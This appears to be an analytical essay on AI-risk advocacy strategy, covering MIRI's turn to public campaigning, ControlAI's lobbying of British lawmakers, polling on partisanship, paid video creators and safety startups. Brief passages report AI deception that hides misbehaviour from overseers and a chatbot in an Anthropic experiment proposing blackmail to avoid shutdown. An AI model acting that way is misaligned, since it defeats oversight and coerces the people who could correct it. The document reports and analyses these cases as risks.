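That discussion began when someone who had read Less Wrong for at least ten years asked why advocates had been so unprepared. The reader thought they could have spent the 2010s training spokespeople, writing explanations for every level of education, preparing answers to common objections and making contacts in politics, then kept all this in reserve until the public was interested. The reader also thought twenty years was enough time to place a generation of sympathetic people in policy jobs, but conceded that much of this was obvious only in hindsight.

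Another essay from 2023 blamed restraint on a mistaken belief that the public would not listen. Its writer thought that arguing with computer enthusiasts online had made advocates lose hope of persuading anyone else. When the writer finally raised the subject with friends outside technology, they agreed at once and even finished some of the arguments. *AI scares and changing public beliefs*, an essay about persuasion from the same period, also reports that laypeople were surprisingly easy to convince and experts in machine learning or cognitive science surprisingly hard. If this is typical, advocates who practiced on technologists underestimated how receptive the public was. But both writers relied on their own conversations, often with friends, who may have agreed partly out of politeness.

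Several people replied that they had been preparing. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, said he had cut back much of his technical work in 2022 to write for experts and the public. He had expected Google to see AI as a threat to its search engine once language models did well enough on a standard knowledge test. Before ChatGPT came out, he had also met well-connected people at a rich person's party who were becoming anxious about AI. He held back one finished paper for months so that it would come out after GPT-4, OpenAI's next major model. The organizer of the volunteers behind AISafety.info had been working for two and a half years. Others pointed to Miles's channel and to the journalist Kelsey Piper, who had written about AI risk for Vox since 2018.

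Advocates still had projects despite their restraint, though much of this work was hard to find. The person who asked the question had followed the subject for a decade without knowing about many of these projects, and said afterwards that Less Wrong was evidently not the center of the field.

A participant who worked in Washington described about ten to twenty acquaintances there who worked on AI policy full-time or mainly out of concern about AI, most of them since before 2022. They had helped restrict China's access to advanced chips. They typically put the chance of extinction between 0.5 and 10 percent, while figures above 30 percent were common on Less Wrong. Because their estimates were lower, they gave more weight to policies that would also be good if no catastrophe was coming. They had prepared for a different campaign from the one the questioner had in mind.

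Perhaps the most serious gap was the lack of prepared demands. Shah had assumed that advocates would ask for more as they gradually convinced more people. The change came faster than he expected, and he said he would have wanted more "huge asks" ready if he had foreseen this. Another participant doubted that this was possible, because nobody had a good plan for making superintelligence safe and so could not tell the public what to support. The questioner answered that even without such a plan, advocates could have prepared measures to buy time, such as regulating large training runs.

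Some participants disagreed and thought 2023 had gone very well. Eminent people had signed the extinction statement, newspapers were sympathetic, and the British government was spending millions on AI safety. They thought only someone who wanted strict international treaties could call the result a failure. People at the center of the field had expected less. *How much to update on recent AI governance moves?*, a conversation between Oliver Habryka, who runs Less Wrong, and MIRI's Nate Soares, includes the admission that the world was grappling with advanced AI "a bunch more (though not necessarily better)" than expected.

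The strongest part of the complaint about 2023 is that advocates were unprepared. Hardly any of the reasons for restraint prevented them from drafting material, training speakers or writing legislation in private, and the fear of making a bad first impression was an especially good reason to prepare.

### Raising the alarm too early

Soon after the extinction statement, a researcher in the field warned that advocates might have been "too successful too soon." The researcher thought AI capable of causing extinction was probably more than ten years away, though it might come sooner. News coverage gave the public a much more urgent impression. By 2028, people might have had several years of useful AI, along with scams, job losses and other ordinary harms, but no extinction. The politicians and scientists who spoke up in 2023 would then look foolish, and the public would dismiss AI risk as another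 failed prediction of doom. If the most dangerous systems arrived shortly afterwards, advocates would need those same people to take a second warning seriously.

The researcher did not conclude that the alarm had been a mistake. The researcher advised advocates to say openly that nobody knows when the danger will come, and to explain that it needs attention anyway because the work takes a long time and early choices have lasting effects. The researcher also advised them not to gloat over winning the argument, because they might lose it again within five years, and to stay on good terms with people who study the present harms of AI, who would probably look right in the meantime.

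One reply was that AI would keep doing impressive things, so few people would think the danger had passed. The researcher accepted this as a strong counterargument. Another participant disagreed, expecting people to grow fond of useful systems and conclude that the pessimists had "cried wolf."

Survey results so far support the more hopeful reply. Pew Research Center (2026) has asked American adults since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned or more excited. The share who were more concerned rose from 38 percent in 2022 to 52 percent in 2023. It then barely changed, and was 52 percent again in June 2026, before that September's wave of alarm. The share who were mainly excited fell from 18 percent in 2021 to 9 percent. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports an October poll in which 64 percent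 said AI was developing too fast.

If the warnings of 2023 had made the public cynical about AI risk in general, concern would probably have fallen over the next three years. These polls don't measure whether people still trust the scientists and organizations that gave the warnings. And because Pew's question is about daily life, someone worried only about losing a job would count as concerned.

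The researcher's test year is still more than a year away, and the alarm of 2026 has begun another period in which warnings could appear to fail. If the public hears that AI could kill everyone and then sees a decade without catastrophe, the same embarrassment could follow on a larger scale. But nobody can time a warning perfectly, and advocates who expect very rapid progress would much rather be five years early than one year late. Admitting uncertainty about dates, as advised, has little downside and would help whether warnings come early or late.

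### What short messages leave out

Holden Karnofsky, who in 2013 had urged MIRI to raise the profile of AI safety among academics, later wrote that nearly everyone could do some good by spreading ideas, but he was wary of simple slogans. He described someone who wants a friend to understand that AI could soon become extremely powerful and that building it carelessly would be dangerous. The point about danger makes sense only after the friend accepts the point about power, which is easier to grasp. So the friend learns that AI will be tremendously important, misses the danger, and decides that the right people or countries had better build it first.

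Karnofsky distinguished a "competition" frame, in which the main question is who builds powerful AI, from a "caution" frame, in which the main question is whether everyone loses because they all rushed. He said he had seen the competition frame win out in several significant cases but felt he shouldn't give details, so readers can't check the claim. He worried most about people in national security, who are used to thinking about rival countries.

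A vague warning that AI is dangerous also suggests that AI is powerful, and people usually want their own side to control powerful things. Such a warning leaves out that a misaligned system could act against the people who built it, whoever they are. A listener who understands this has a reason to favor going slowly and cooperating with rivals.

Karnofsky was equally concerned that people should understand deception. Suppose AI systems cause some frightening incidents, companies respond by training them not to misbehave, and the incidents stop, but only because the systems have learned to behave well when they would otherwise get caught. People who know only that AI systems have done alarming things will find the improvement reassuring, because they don't understand how training could produce deception and so won't ask for better evidence. The break-outs that OpenAI and Anthropic announced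 in the summer of 2026 make this more pressing, since people who heard about them may take several months without incidents as proof that the companies have fixed the problem.

Karnofsky's standard for good outreach was that listeners should be able to defend a reasonable position in a detailed back-and-forth, not just repeat a few words or nod along. The 2023 extinction statement gives no argument, so it could not prepare people to do this on its own, though it may have made them more willing to listen to someone who could.

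American opinion now looks somewhat as he feared. A Politico poll, summarized in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026), found that 63 percent of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Yet respondents were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind other countries. Many, especially Trump voters, gave priority to staying ahead of rivals such as China. Some may understand the danger but think that a Chinese lead would be worse. Still, accepting that AI could destroy humanity has clearly not been enough to persuade everyone to adopt the caution frame.

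The Quinnipiac University Poll of September 2026 suggests another gap in understanding. A computer scientist at the university said of the results that Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humans. The fear of misuse is reasonable, but people who have it can easily also want their own side to have the best AI.

A standard as high as Karnofsky's limits how many people outreach can reach. A voter does not need to explain deceptive behavior to support a law requiring safety tests, just as supporters of aviation rules do not need to understand metal fatigue. Leaving out difficult topics can also make a case stronger. One participant in the 2023 discussion thought most people were open to a simple argument that very capable AI could be dangerous, and that popular material about exotic decision theory or the nature of consciousness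 would make that argument harder to defend. Karnofsky's standard seems better suited to technology audiences. Programmers can follow a fairly technical explanation, and they may one day have to decide whether to join an AI company. Understanding only half of the argument could do real harm when they make that decision.

### Polarization

The essay on AI scares draws its main warning from climate change. As evidence accumulated and experts came to agree, about half of the American public became more skeptical that humans were causing the problem. The writer, who has done academic research on cognitive biases, thinks this happened because people benefit socially from sharing the beliefs of those around them. Arguments for the group's view come to mind easily, and evidence against it is unpleasant to think about. More evidence may not change many minds once a belief marks someone as belonging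 to a side.

On this view, advocates can make things worse by being forceful. A speaker who sounds completely certain implies that anyone who disagrees is an idiot, which gives the audience an excuse to think the same of the speaker. When Yudkowsky puts the chance of doom at 99 percent given certain assumptions, to use the writer's example, most listeners will leave before hearing the assumptions. The writer recommends listening, showing respect and letting people go away to think. Their first conversation with a friend who had worked at DeepMind went badly. A second, gentler one doesn't seem to have changed either person's mind, but it revealed that they mainly disagreed about timing. The friend thought dangerous AI was about 30 years away, if it came at all, and saw no point in worrying yet.

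American opinion about AI did not initially follow the climate pattern. Tech Brew (2025) reports that in Pew's 2021 and 2023 surveys, Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to be more concerned than excited about AI. By 2025 the gap had vanished, although the parties still differed on regulation, according to Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*. *U.S. public attitudes on artificial intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 2,519 adults in October 2025, also found that Republicans and Democrats considered AI almost equally risky.

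By September 2026, a gap had opened in the opposite direction, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). Support for regulation is less divided. In an AI Policy Institute poll, majorities of both parties wanted the government to review the most advanced models before their wide release, according to the Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?*

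| Survey | Response | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, 2025, in Tech Brew | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 51% | 50% |
| Eom and colleagues, October 2025 | AI is very or extremely risky for society | 48.7% | 47.0% |
| YouGov, September 2026 | Risks of AI are very serious | 53% | 29% |
| AI Policy Institute, in Star-Telegram | Support a formal review before release | 76% | 64% |

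Because the questions differ, the table cannot show exactly how much opinion changed in a year. But a 24-point gap is hard to explain by wording alone, particularly since YouGov also found liberals' and conservatives' views on extinction risk moving apart.

Forceful advocates do not seem to be the main cause of the partisan split over AI. In 2023 one participant in the online debate guessed that any split would put alarm on the right and enthusiasm for technology on the left, which is nearly the reverse of what happened. The change of government is a better explanation. Axios (2026) reported in May that OpenAI's reputation score was 12 points higher among Republicans than among Democrats, up from 1 point in 2024, and suggested that President Trump's embrace of AI may have reassured some Republicans. Anthropic, which had angered the Trump administration by refusing to lift safeguards against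 mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, had a gap of only 1 point. People seem to be taking cues from their party's relationship with each company.

AI also differs from climate change in an encouraging way. Conservatives have not become less worried about extinction since 2023, so the split comes from rising concern on one side, not a backlash on the other. Rothschild (2026), in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*, reported that only slightly more voters trusted Republicans than Democrats to handle AI, so neither party has a clear advantage on the issue. The warning about polarization has partly come true, but not in its most damaging form. A partisan split could still stop legislation if it spreads from views about danger to views about policy.

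None of these surveys looks separately at people who work in technology, whose older divisions have less to do with political party. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) describes an emerging identity-based conflict between people worried mainly about the present harms of AI and people worried about future catastrophe. The Future of Life Institute's letter calling for a pause, which gained more than 30,000 signatures and drew heartfelt criticism from many who worked on AI policy, made this conflict public.

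Some advocates had anticipated this. Around 2019, a member of the Future of Humanity Institute suggested that each camp attend the other's conferences and write papers in the other's language, but nobody had time to organize it. By 2026 the technology world also included well-funded opponents of regulation, so a programmer who hears about AI risk today probably already associates it with a faction. Advocates therefore have good reason to be careful about tone with technology audiences, even if tone explains little about how Republicans and Democrats came to differ.

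### What campaigning does to advocates' own thinking

Some advocates avoided mass persuasion mainly to protect the way they reasoned among themselves. Suppose a group has two arguments for the same conclusion, one sound but dull and the other vivid but flawed. The vivid one gets more attention, so members repeat it. Anyone who points out the flaw seems to be helping the other side, and newcomers attracted by the argument never learn about the flaw. After a few years, the group can come to believe something it would once have rejected, even if no one has lied.

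Participants in the 2023 discussion recalled that people around MIRI and Less Wrong had resisted broad campaigning for reasons like this. A mid-2022 contest for short, persuasive statements about AI risk was very controversial there because it looked too much like political advocacy. One of its organizers said that they had not planned to use the entries for direct outreach and that almost none were very good. The same organizer thought the reaction was fair for a research community but had discouraged advocacy that many of its members later considered necessary.

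Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, described two ways the AI safety community could develop. In the first, it becomes the group that knows the most about advanced AI systems, and talented researchers join because the conversation is so good. When the public demands regulation, it can supply competent people to carry it out. In the second, it comes to resemble the environmental movement, with more supporters but less interest in getting the details right. Ngo thought environmentalists had often blocked useful technologies such as nuclear power, and feared that safety campaigners would come to oppose valuable alignment research because AI companies might benefit from it. He already saw signs of this. Someone had called a friend of his who worked in machine learning "worse than Hitler," and some people hesitated to pay for ChatGPT because it felt like contributing to the problem.

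Ngo called his scenarios exaggerated, and he added a note about his employer after a reader asked him to. Another reader suggested the reverse scenarios, in which the research community might make slow progress on narrow problems while drawing more talent into AI development, and the broad movement might win national laws, international agreements and huge investment in solutions, as environmentalists did for clean energy. Several people also objected that refusing to pay a leading AI company was reasonable for anyone who thought it was making the world more dangerous.

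Ngo's evidence is a few anecdotes, and nobody has measured whether campaigners reason worse than researchers with similar views. The mechanism is plausible, though, and it gets stronger as a movement grows, because popular arguments bring greater rewards and admitting a mistake does more damage. A contributor to a 2023 debate about pausing AI thought heavy public pressure could affect AI companies in a similar way, and that they might put their effort into looking good instead of doing what was good.

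Ngo wanted advocates to think about how campaigning affects their own culture, which they can do while speaking in public. He did not ask them to stop. Holding back also has intellectual drawbacks. Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour attack the habit of publicly supporting only what seems feasible while believing that a halt to AI would be best. People who do this deprive their colleagues of a chance to hear the stronger view and argue with it.

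## The case for taking the argument to the whole public

For most of its history, MIRI treated outreach as a way to find people who might do technical work. In 2023 it decided that governments would have to stop AI companies from building superintelligence, and that politicians would not act unless they and their voters understood the danger. Other advocates have since briefed hundreds of lawmakers, paid video makers to cover the subject and marched outside AI companies. If these advocates are right that governments must intervene, persuading more programmers might help but could not be enough.

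### Why MIRI changed its audience

MIRI changed course partly because its technical work had gone badly. Soares wrote in December 2020 that the research push MIRI began in 2017 had largely failed. Then GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 impressed some of the staff more than they had expected, and they feared that little time was left. Recruiting people to solve alignment makes less sense if nobody is likely to solve it in time.

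The public's reaction gave MIRI some hope. In February 2023 Yudkowsky gave an interview to the podcast *Bankless*, and in March he wrote an article for TIME calling for an indefinite worldwide ban on new large training runs, enforced by international agreement. The public received both better than MIRI had expected. The article was TIME's most visited page for a week, and many people with no background in the subject responded sensibly when they first heard about it. Hinton and Bengio then spoke publicly about the danger, and the extinction statement followed. When MIRI's new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, attended a Senate forum on AI, Majority Leader Chuck Schumer opened it by asking the guests how likely they thought doomsday was.

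None of this measured public opinion. *Bankless* is a podcast about cryptocurrency, so many of its listeners belong to the technology audience that MIRI was moving away from. The visitor count for the TIME article includes readers who thought it absurd, and the extinction statement mostly shows a change among scientists and executives. But although MIRI considered political efforts very unlikely to succeed, it thought everything else it knew of was even less likely to work.

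Later campaigns also used the extinction statement, because a politician can read it in seconds and recognize some of the names. Gabriel Alfour, who devised the main campaign of the British advocacy group ControlAI, shares it more than any other evidence. By 2026 he thought that it was getting old and that the people involved had been less explicit since.

Lisa Thiergart, a colleague at MIRI, disagreed in a footnote to the announcement. She accepted that campaigning could help in the short term but thought MIRI was better at research. She thought the field most lacked strong technical arguments for government scientists, regulators and decision-makers at AI companies. She expected more from influencing those companies and building a scientific consensus than from major regulation within one to three years. Her forecast about regulation has held up fairly well in Washington, where Congress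 had done little to restrain the industry by September 2026, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). Her alternative has a mixed record, as the leaders of several AI companies now ask for more government oversight but have kept building more powerful systems.

A commenter on the announcement thought MIRI was giving up on research too early. They estimated that only 10 to 20 people had ever tried original approaches to alignment, and that many of them shared the same assumptions, so their failure was weak evidence that the problem is hopeless. If so, that would be a reason for more outreach to unusual technical minds. Another commenter worried that if MIRI built its public case on the difficulty of alignment, and companies then seemed to make progress, people would stop listening to MIRI even if the progress was illusory. A defender replied that MIRI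 makes other arguments too, but believes this one and ought to say so.

### MIRI's refusal to soften the message

MIRI's 2024 communications strategy aimed to convince major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. Laws usually come out of bargaining, and MIRI expected bargaining to weaken any serious AI law until it was useless. It saw one way to avoid this: politicians had to understand for themselves that misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone, including their own children. In the meantime, MIRI asked governments and companies to prepare an "off-switch," the legal and technical means to halt dangerous projects if they later decided to.

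MIRI's main audience was policymakers and their staff. It also wanted to reach their advisers, particularly people with experience in national security, and the general public, whose demands elected politicians try to meet. It did not expect to convince a large majority of recognized AI experts and didn't think it had to. Most of the new material would be introductory, but MIRI reserved some effort for deeply technical people, whom it considered its strongest advocates and the hardest for a charismatic opponent to win over. It also saw talking to them as a way of "putting ourselves on trial," because it thought only a technical audience could hold it to a high standard.

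Several people had advised MIRI to be more diplomatic. It refused, partly because many other organizations already took the pragmatic approach. MIRI said that many staff at those organizations agreed with it in private but gave a weaker version in public, which left room for one group to state the full view openly. It also thought that audiences were tired of political maneuvering and that a mild message would never persuade anyone to take a step as drastic as a worldwide halt.

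MIRI's staff agreed on the message but not on how to deliver it. Mitchell Howe, a writer MIRI hired that year, describes the difficulties in *MIRI Communications Team 2024 Recap*. Senior staff knew the many ways clever people misunderstand the argument, while the new writers had experience teaching hard subjects to ordinary audiences. The two groups often doubted each other's approach, and by spring the head of communications considered this a major obstacle to publishing anything. MIRI began testing messages on people, and its new website missed its planned launch dates. After two decades of talking to technical people, MIRI seems to have understood their objections much better than anyone else's.

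### The reception of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

MIRI's largest attempt to reach everyone was *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that Yudkowsky and Soares published in 2025. According to MIRI (2025), the book reached number seven on the New York Times nonfiction list, their interviews drew millions of views, and several members of Congress said it had influenced their thinking. Some journalists called it a must-read and others dismissed it. MIRI thought it was "early to confidently assess" the book's impact, and planned to hire someone to measure which arguments work.

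One critical reviewer objected that Yudkowsky first made his case when he expected programmers to write AI systems by hand, and that his conclusions had not changed now that companies train neural networks on huge amounts of human writing. The reviewer suggested that such systems might absorb human values from that writing. A MIRI employee replied that the argument never depended on the method. The employee said that it is far easier to make a very capable system that is indifferent to human welfare than one that cares about it, however people build it, and that training makes the result harder to understand. Technical readers can assess these arguments more closely than most of the public can, which is a reason to keep them in the audience.

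Karnofsky feared that slogans would leave people half-informed, but a supporter of the book was worried about boring them with qualifications. In the supporter's view, the title was short and frightening enough to spread, but safety researchers responded with corrections and alternative scenarios that left the public thinking the matter was complicated and probably less worrying than it had seemed. Neither of them offered data on what readers concluded.

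MIRI's donors may also have had doubts about the new direction. When Scott Alexander was making grants for AI safety, he asked MIRI why he should fund it instead of newer, more prestigious groups. In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, he recalls the answer as "moral clarity." Before its December 2025 fundraiser, its first in six years, MIRI wondered whether people who paid for its research would also pay for public campaigning. The fundraiser brought in just over $1.8 million, well short of the $4.4 million MIRI had hoped for. The shortfall is consistent with that worry, though it could have other causes.

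### Alfour's case for informing people

Alfour argued in February 2026 that advocates worry too much about persuasion. He reasons that most people, including most politicians, have never heard of superintelligence, the risk of extinction or what preventing it would take, but nearly everyone already cares about staying alive. Someone who learns of the danger will therefore care about it without much further persuasion. If he is right, campaigners mainly need to get people's attention, inform them and give them something to do. An organization that spends years becoming respectable before it mentions extinction is then working on persuasion, the easiest step.

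He offered ControlAI's experience as proof. Experts had warned the group that politicians could not handle hearing about extinction or binding regulation, and some recommended sticking to current issues. ControlAI emailed British lawmakers anyway and briefed more than 150 of them. By February, 112 had supported its campaign.

Alfour also thinks others avoid the direct approach because the safety community keeps producing respectable alternatives to it. An investor who worries about extinction can put money into Anthropic, and an engineer can join an AI company's safety department or a group that tests models. Each choice is defensible, but in his view they have together kept worried people from warning the public for about ten years. He blames this partly on personal and financial ties to AI companies.

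*The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, another essay from 2026, supports part of this. It argues that good safety practices already exist and that governments fail to enforce them because awareness is low. But it also says that most people who shape AI policy do not believe the problem exists. Someone who has heard the argument and rejected it needs persuading, a step Alfour says campaigners can mostly skip.

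Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's founder, counts briefings, public supporters and parliamentary activity as success. In the *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report* (2026), he reports 279 lawmakers briefed by March 2026, two debates in the House of Lords and a series of hearings in the Canadian Parliament.

Commenters on Alfour's essay thought this was weak evidence. One counted only 35 of the 650 members of the House of Commons among the supporters. The commenter searched for statements on AI by five of them and found a single speech about superintelligence. The other four had either said nothing about AI or talked about matters such as deepfakes and data centers. Another commenter argued that attention may be enough to get a signature on a vague statement, but that passing a law that costs companies a lot of money takes politicians who really believe in the danger. Alfour answered that he had set out to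 show the experts were wrong about what politicians would tolerate, not to write an impact report.

In May, *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* (lgonza, 2026) compared the campaign with eight others in Britain. Its two writers disclosed a conflict of interest, as both came from a community that works with ControlAI. By then ControlAI had 125 supporters, 93 of them at Westminster and the rest in the devolved legislatures. About 48.5 percent of the politicians it met who were not already supporters signed after a meeting. With about three people doing the briefings, it had gained roughly 94 supporters a year. The People's Pledge, a 2011 campaign for a referendum on leaving the European Union, gained 87 in about a year with well-connected founders and a popular cause.

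That recruitment rate is impressive, but it doesn't establish Alfour's claim about persuasion. Politicians who accept a meeting are probably more open to the subject than those who ignore the email. Signing the statement also commits them to little on the disputed point. Signatories note that scientists and company heads have called extinction risk a priority, add that superintelligence would compromise national and global security, and ask the government to keep its promise of binding regulation. A politician could sign it while thinking extinction very unlikely, and it doesn't include a call for the ban that ControlAI wants.

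Changing the law is a harder test of public outreach than gaining supporters. In March 2026, eleven members of three parties co-sponsored an amendment that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centers or AI systems in an emergency. ControlAI helped draft it, but the House of Commons had not considered it by early May. Friends of the Earth, which had far more staff, needed about three and a half years to win Britain's 2008 climate law.

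Alfour's premise about ignorance has also become less true, at least in the United States, where most adults now tell pollsters they are concerned about AI's threat to human survival. But in September, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development, not stop it, which is less than MIRI and ControlAI ask for.

### Paying people who already have an audience

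ControlAI and others also try to reach the public through established online video creators. The Future of Life Institute had funded 30 media projects and planned to spend $100,000 a month, according to the Philadelphia Inquirer's April 2026 report *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. The Frame Fellowship supported experienced creators for eight weeks and required them to devote 60 percent of their output to AI's effects on society. In Frame's *The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety*, the organizers estimate that the fellows' 260 or more pieces drew over 7 million views.

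In July 2026, nearly 60 creators spent a month in Berkeley at a bootcamp called Plz Don't Kill Us, which MIRI partly funded. They had to post a short video every day, on any subject. In Transformer's *Plz Don't Kill Us*, one organizer, a MIRI employee, said he hoped for more "views per dollar" than advertising would get. Most of the creators did not find a large audience. The organizers said they would welcome videos that argued against worrying about extinction, but the reporter watched hundreds of the bootcamp's videos and never saw one.

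Reports on this work mix view counts from several organizations, and only some of them belong to ControlAI.

| Video | Views | Who was behind it | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| All videos on ControlAI's own channel, 2025–26 | Just over 8,000 | ControlAI | The Philadelphia Inquirer |
| One YouTube collaboration | 1.6 million | A creator, with payment from ControlAI | The Philadelphia Inquirer |
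| An episode of the science show SciShow | 1.8 million | SciShow, with sponsorship from ControlAI | The Philadelphia Inquirer |
| Trailer for the documentary *The AI Doc* | 5.8 million | The film's makers | The Philadelphia Inquirer |
| Video about an Anthropic experiment | 10 million | Drew Spartz's channel, Species | The Philadelphia Inquirer |
| Video about data centers' water use | More than 6 million | A fellow at the July bootcamp | Transformer |

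One of ControlAI's paid collaborations drew about 200 times as many views as everything on its own channel, which is a good reason to work with creators who already have an audience. But view counts are weak evidence of what people believe. Hank Green, who made the sponsored SciShow episode, said he leaned toward thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us." The water-use video debunked misinformation about data centers and was not about extinction.

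The search for views can change a message, as Spartz's video shows. It flopped at first under a title containing the word "blackmail," a reference to an experiment in which a chatbot suggested it could use blackmail to avoid a shutdown. He changed the word to "murder," based on a detail buried in Anthropic's paper, and the video became a hit. Advocates who favored restraint had worried about this incentive. Paid campaigns also expose advocates to the charge of faking a grassroots movement. The investor Marc Andreessen called the bootcamp's backers a "lifestyle grift," and one fellow conceded that the technical definition of faking fit.

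### Jobs, data centers and the charge of changing the subject

Some advocates think the message itself is too narrow. In *The AI safety movement needs normies*, an April 2026 essay in Transformer, Celia Ford argued that the movement had excluded the public by design, relying on long technical posts and private meetings, and that lobbyists and populist politicians had filled the gap. A protest outside Anthropic's office in March 2026 drew between a few dozen and a couple hundred people, mostly white men, many with signs that meant little to outsiders. In a poll by the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, the public ranked existential risk last among its worries about AI.

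Ford wants advocates to begin with worries people already have, such as jobs, surveillance and their children's use of chatbots. John Sherman, a former television producer who took up the cause after reading Yudkowsky's TIME article, calls these worries "side roads" to the destination. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First expects Congress to pass AI laws regardless, and thinks organized groups will determine what those laws cover. McCoy sees the same complaint behind these worries, that a few unaccountable billionaires are gathering enormous power.

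Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy, fears that a movement that took up every grievance about AI would end up dropping the risk of extinction. Limits on data centers attract popular support but may be poor policy. Leicht considers expert credibility and broad, vague support for regulation to be the field's main assets, and thinks a badly run popular movement could damage both. One reader who responded to Ford in Transformer accused her of confusing AI safety with the much wider subject of AI governance. The reader argued that unemployment is a serious problem, but a different one from an AI system acting against its overseers. Ford had also suggested focusing on the people AI affects most, which makes little sense for a danger that would kill everyone. Another reader warned that her approach could tie the cause to the left while the right held power.

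The reader's distinction is correct for remedies, since retraining laid-off workers would not make a misaligned system safer. How much it matters for campaigning depends on what advocates ask their allies to support. According to Transformer's November 2025 report *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, PauseAI's American branch welcomes people with any worry about AI, provided they agree with its proposed solutions. This lets the group gain members without adding demands. ControlAI is stricter and refuses to support any policy that does not address extinction, including data-center moratoriums.

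Even an alliance behind one demand could be uncomfortable for technical people. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works at an AI startup, expected people with a poor understanding of AI to overwhelm any broad coalition, citing the dispute over data centers' water use. This tension later appeared at the July bootcamp, where the most successful video about AI rebutted claims that some potential allies care about deeply.

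### Violence against AI executives

In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over an activist's alleged threat. On April 10, 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home, and police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters. According to Ford, officers reportedly found a document in his bag with the names and home addresses of other AI executives. He had written online about extinction from AI and reportedly posted 34 messages in PauseAI's public chat group. PauseAI condemned the attack and all forms of violence. Within two days police arrested two other people, who reportedly had no connection to the 20-year-old, over shots at the house.

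Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, and other industry figures blamed inflammatory rhetoric from "doomers" for the firebombing. Ford suggested that the community had alarmed people before building a movement that could turn their fear into political action. She pointed out that decades of dire warnings about climate change have not produced similar violence against oil executives. A single suspect is too little evidence for either explanation, and OpenAI has an obvious interest in linking its critics to the attack.

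Advocates control their own language. The Center for AI Safety parted ways with Sherman about two weeks after hiring him, when clips surfaced of him saying that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. He later said he regretted the words and had meant that the public would want to shut the race down. A speaker who tells people that a few companies may kill everyone should expect some listeners to be desperate, and so has a strong reason to condemn violence plainly and offer them lawful ways to act.

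### What becomes of the technology audience

If governments decide the outcome, technologists matter more as witnesses than as possible researchers. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence, and several employees of AI companies endorsed it. They included a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind, who said that existential catastrophe was the most likely result of the current path. Their support makes it harder to dismiss the bill as the work of people who don't understand the technology. Fortune judged it unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that a British bill has the same aim.

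Technologists can also find faults that most voters would miss. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence to include AI that matches human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks." A programmer might reasonably ask whether products already on sale meet that definition, and the answer matters because violators could spend up to 20 years in prison.

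But a campaign for the whole public can make technologists harder to win over. Sherman wants to make unsafe AI bad for business, and an engineer who owns shares in an AI startup may take that as a threat. Alfour treats safety jobs at AI companies as a way of avoiding the real work, but a worried programmer is likely to see them as the obvious way to help. The public may also distrust anyone from the industry. CJ the X, a video essayist who has advised MIRI, said the people warning about AI use it more than anybody else and seem to love it. An advocate trying to reach angry voters therefore has a reason to keep some distance from Silicon Valley, and so has less to offer a founder who shares the worry and wants to build something useful.

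## The case for recruiting entrepreneurs and investors

Some advocates want founders who are worried about AI to start companies whose products make it safer. Founders already know how to start companies, and they may not want to do research, lobby politicians or make videos. AE Studio, a software consultancy that also does alignment research, made this case in 2024. Its staff thought advocates too often asked people to join a debate or worry about their impact, and too rarely gave them something specific to do.

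This invitation is easier to accept than the full argument about superintelligence, because a founder only has to see a specific problem that somebody will pay to fix.

### How a safety problem becomes a business

Suppose a bank wants AI agents to edit its payment software but fears that one of them will delete customer records. A startup sells the bank a tool that checks each edit. Investors see from the sale that a market exists, and their money pays for engineers who would never have applied for a grant-funded research post. As agents improve, the engineers have to solve harder versions of the problem. With luck, some of what they learn will apply to systems that could threaten human survival.

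AE Studio gave several reasons to expect more from companies like this than from charities alone. Alignment is such a large problem that researchers can work on it for years without knowing whether they are making progress, while a company with customers soon finds out whether it has solved a smaller one. Venture investors can fund experiments that existing organizations consider too risky, because one great success makes up for many failures. Employees who get rich from their shares can later fund other people's safety work. AE Studio even welcomed founders who only wanted money, as long as someone could check that they delivered what they promised.

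That condition is hard to meet in alignment. The bank can see whether the tool blocked a bad edit, but not whether the same method would restrain a system much smarter than its makers. AE Studio acknowledged a related weakness in companies guided by their customers, which respond to what society believes about the danger and only indirectly to the danger itself. It considered this weakness often worth accepting.

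In the online discussion that followed, one person warned founders against copying their investors' appetite for risk, because an investor with fifty companies can afford to lose forty-five of them, while a founder has only one. Another expected the leading AI companies to become desperate for alignment expertise within three to five years, so a safety startup could plan to sell itself to one of them. That plan would give founders a reason to keep useful discoveries private, even though other safety researchers would benefit from reading them.

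### Selling to a handful of researchers

Lukas Petersson's company, now called Andon Labs, went through Y Combinator, a well-known startup program, in the winter of 2024. He later gave a talk about the experience and wrote it up for both the startup and AI safety communities. *AI Safety as a YC Startup* argues that AI safety is a problem and that "people pay to solve problems." Another version, posted on a discussion forum, compares the opportunity to antivirus software, which became a large business once personal computers spread in the 1980s.

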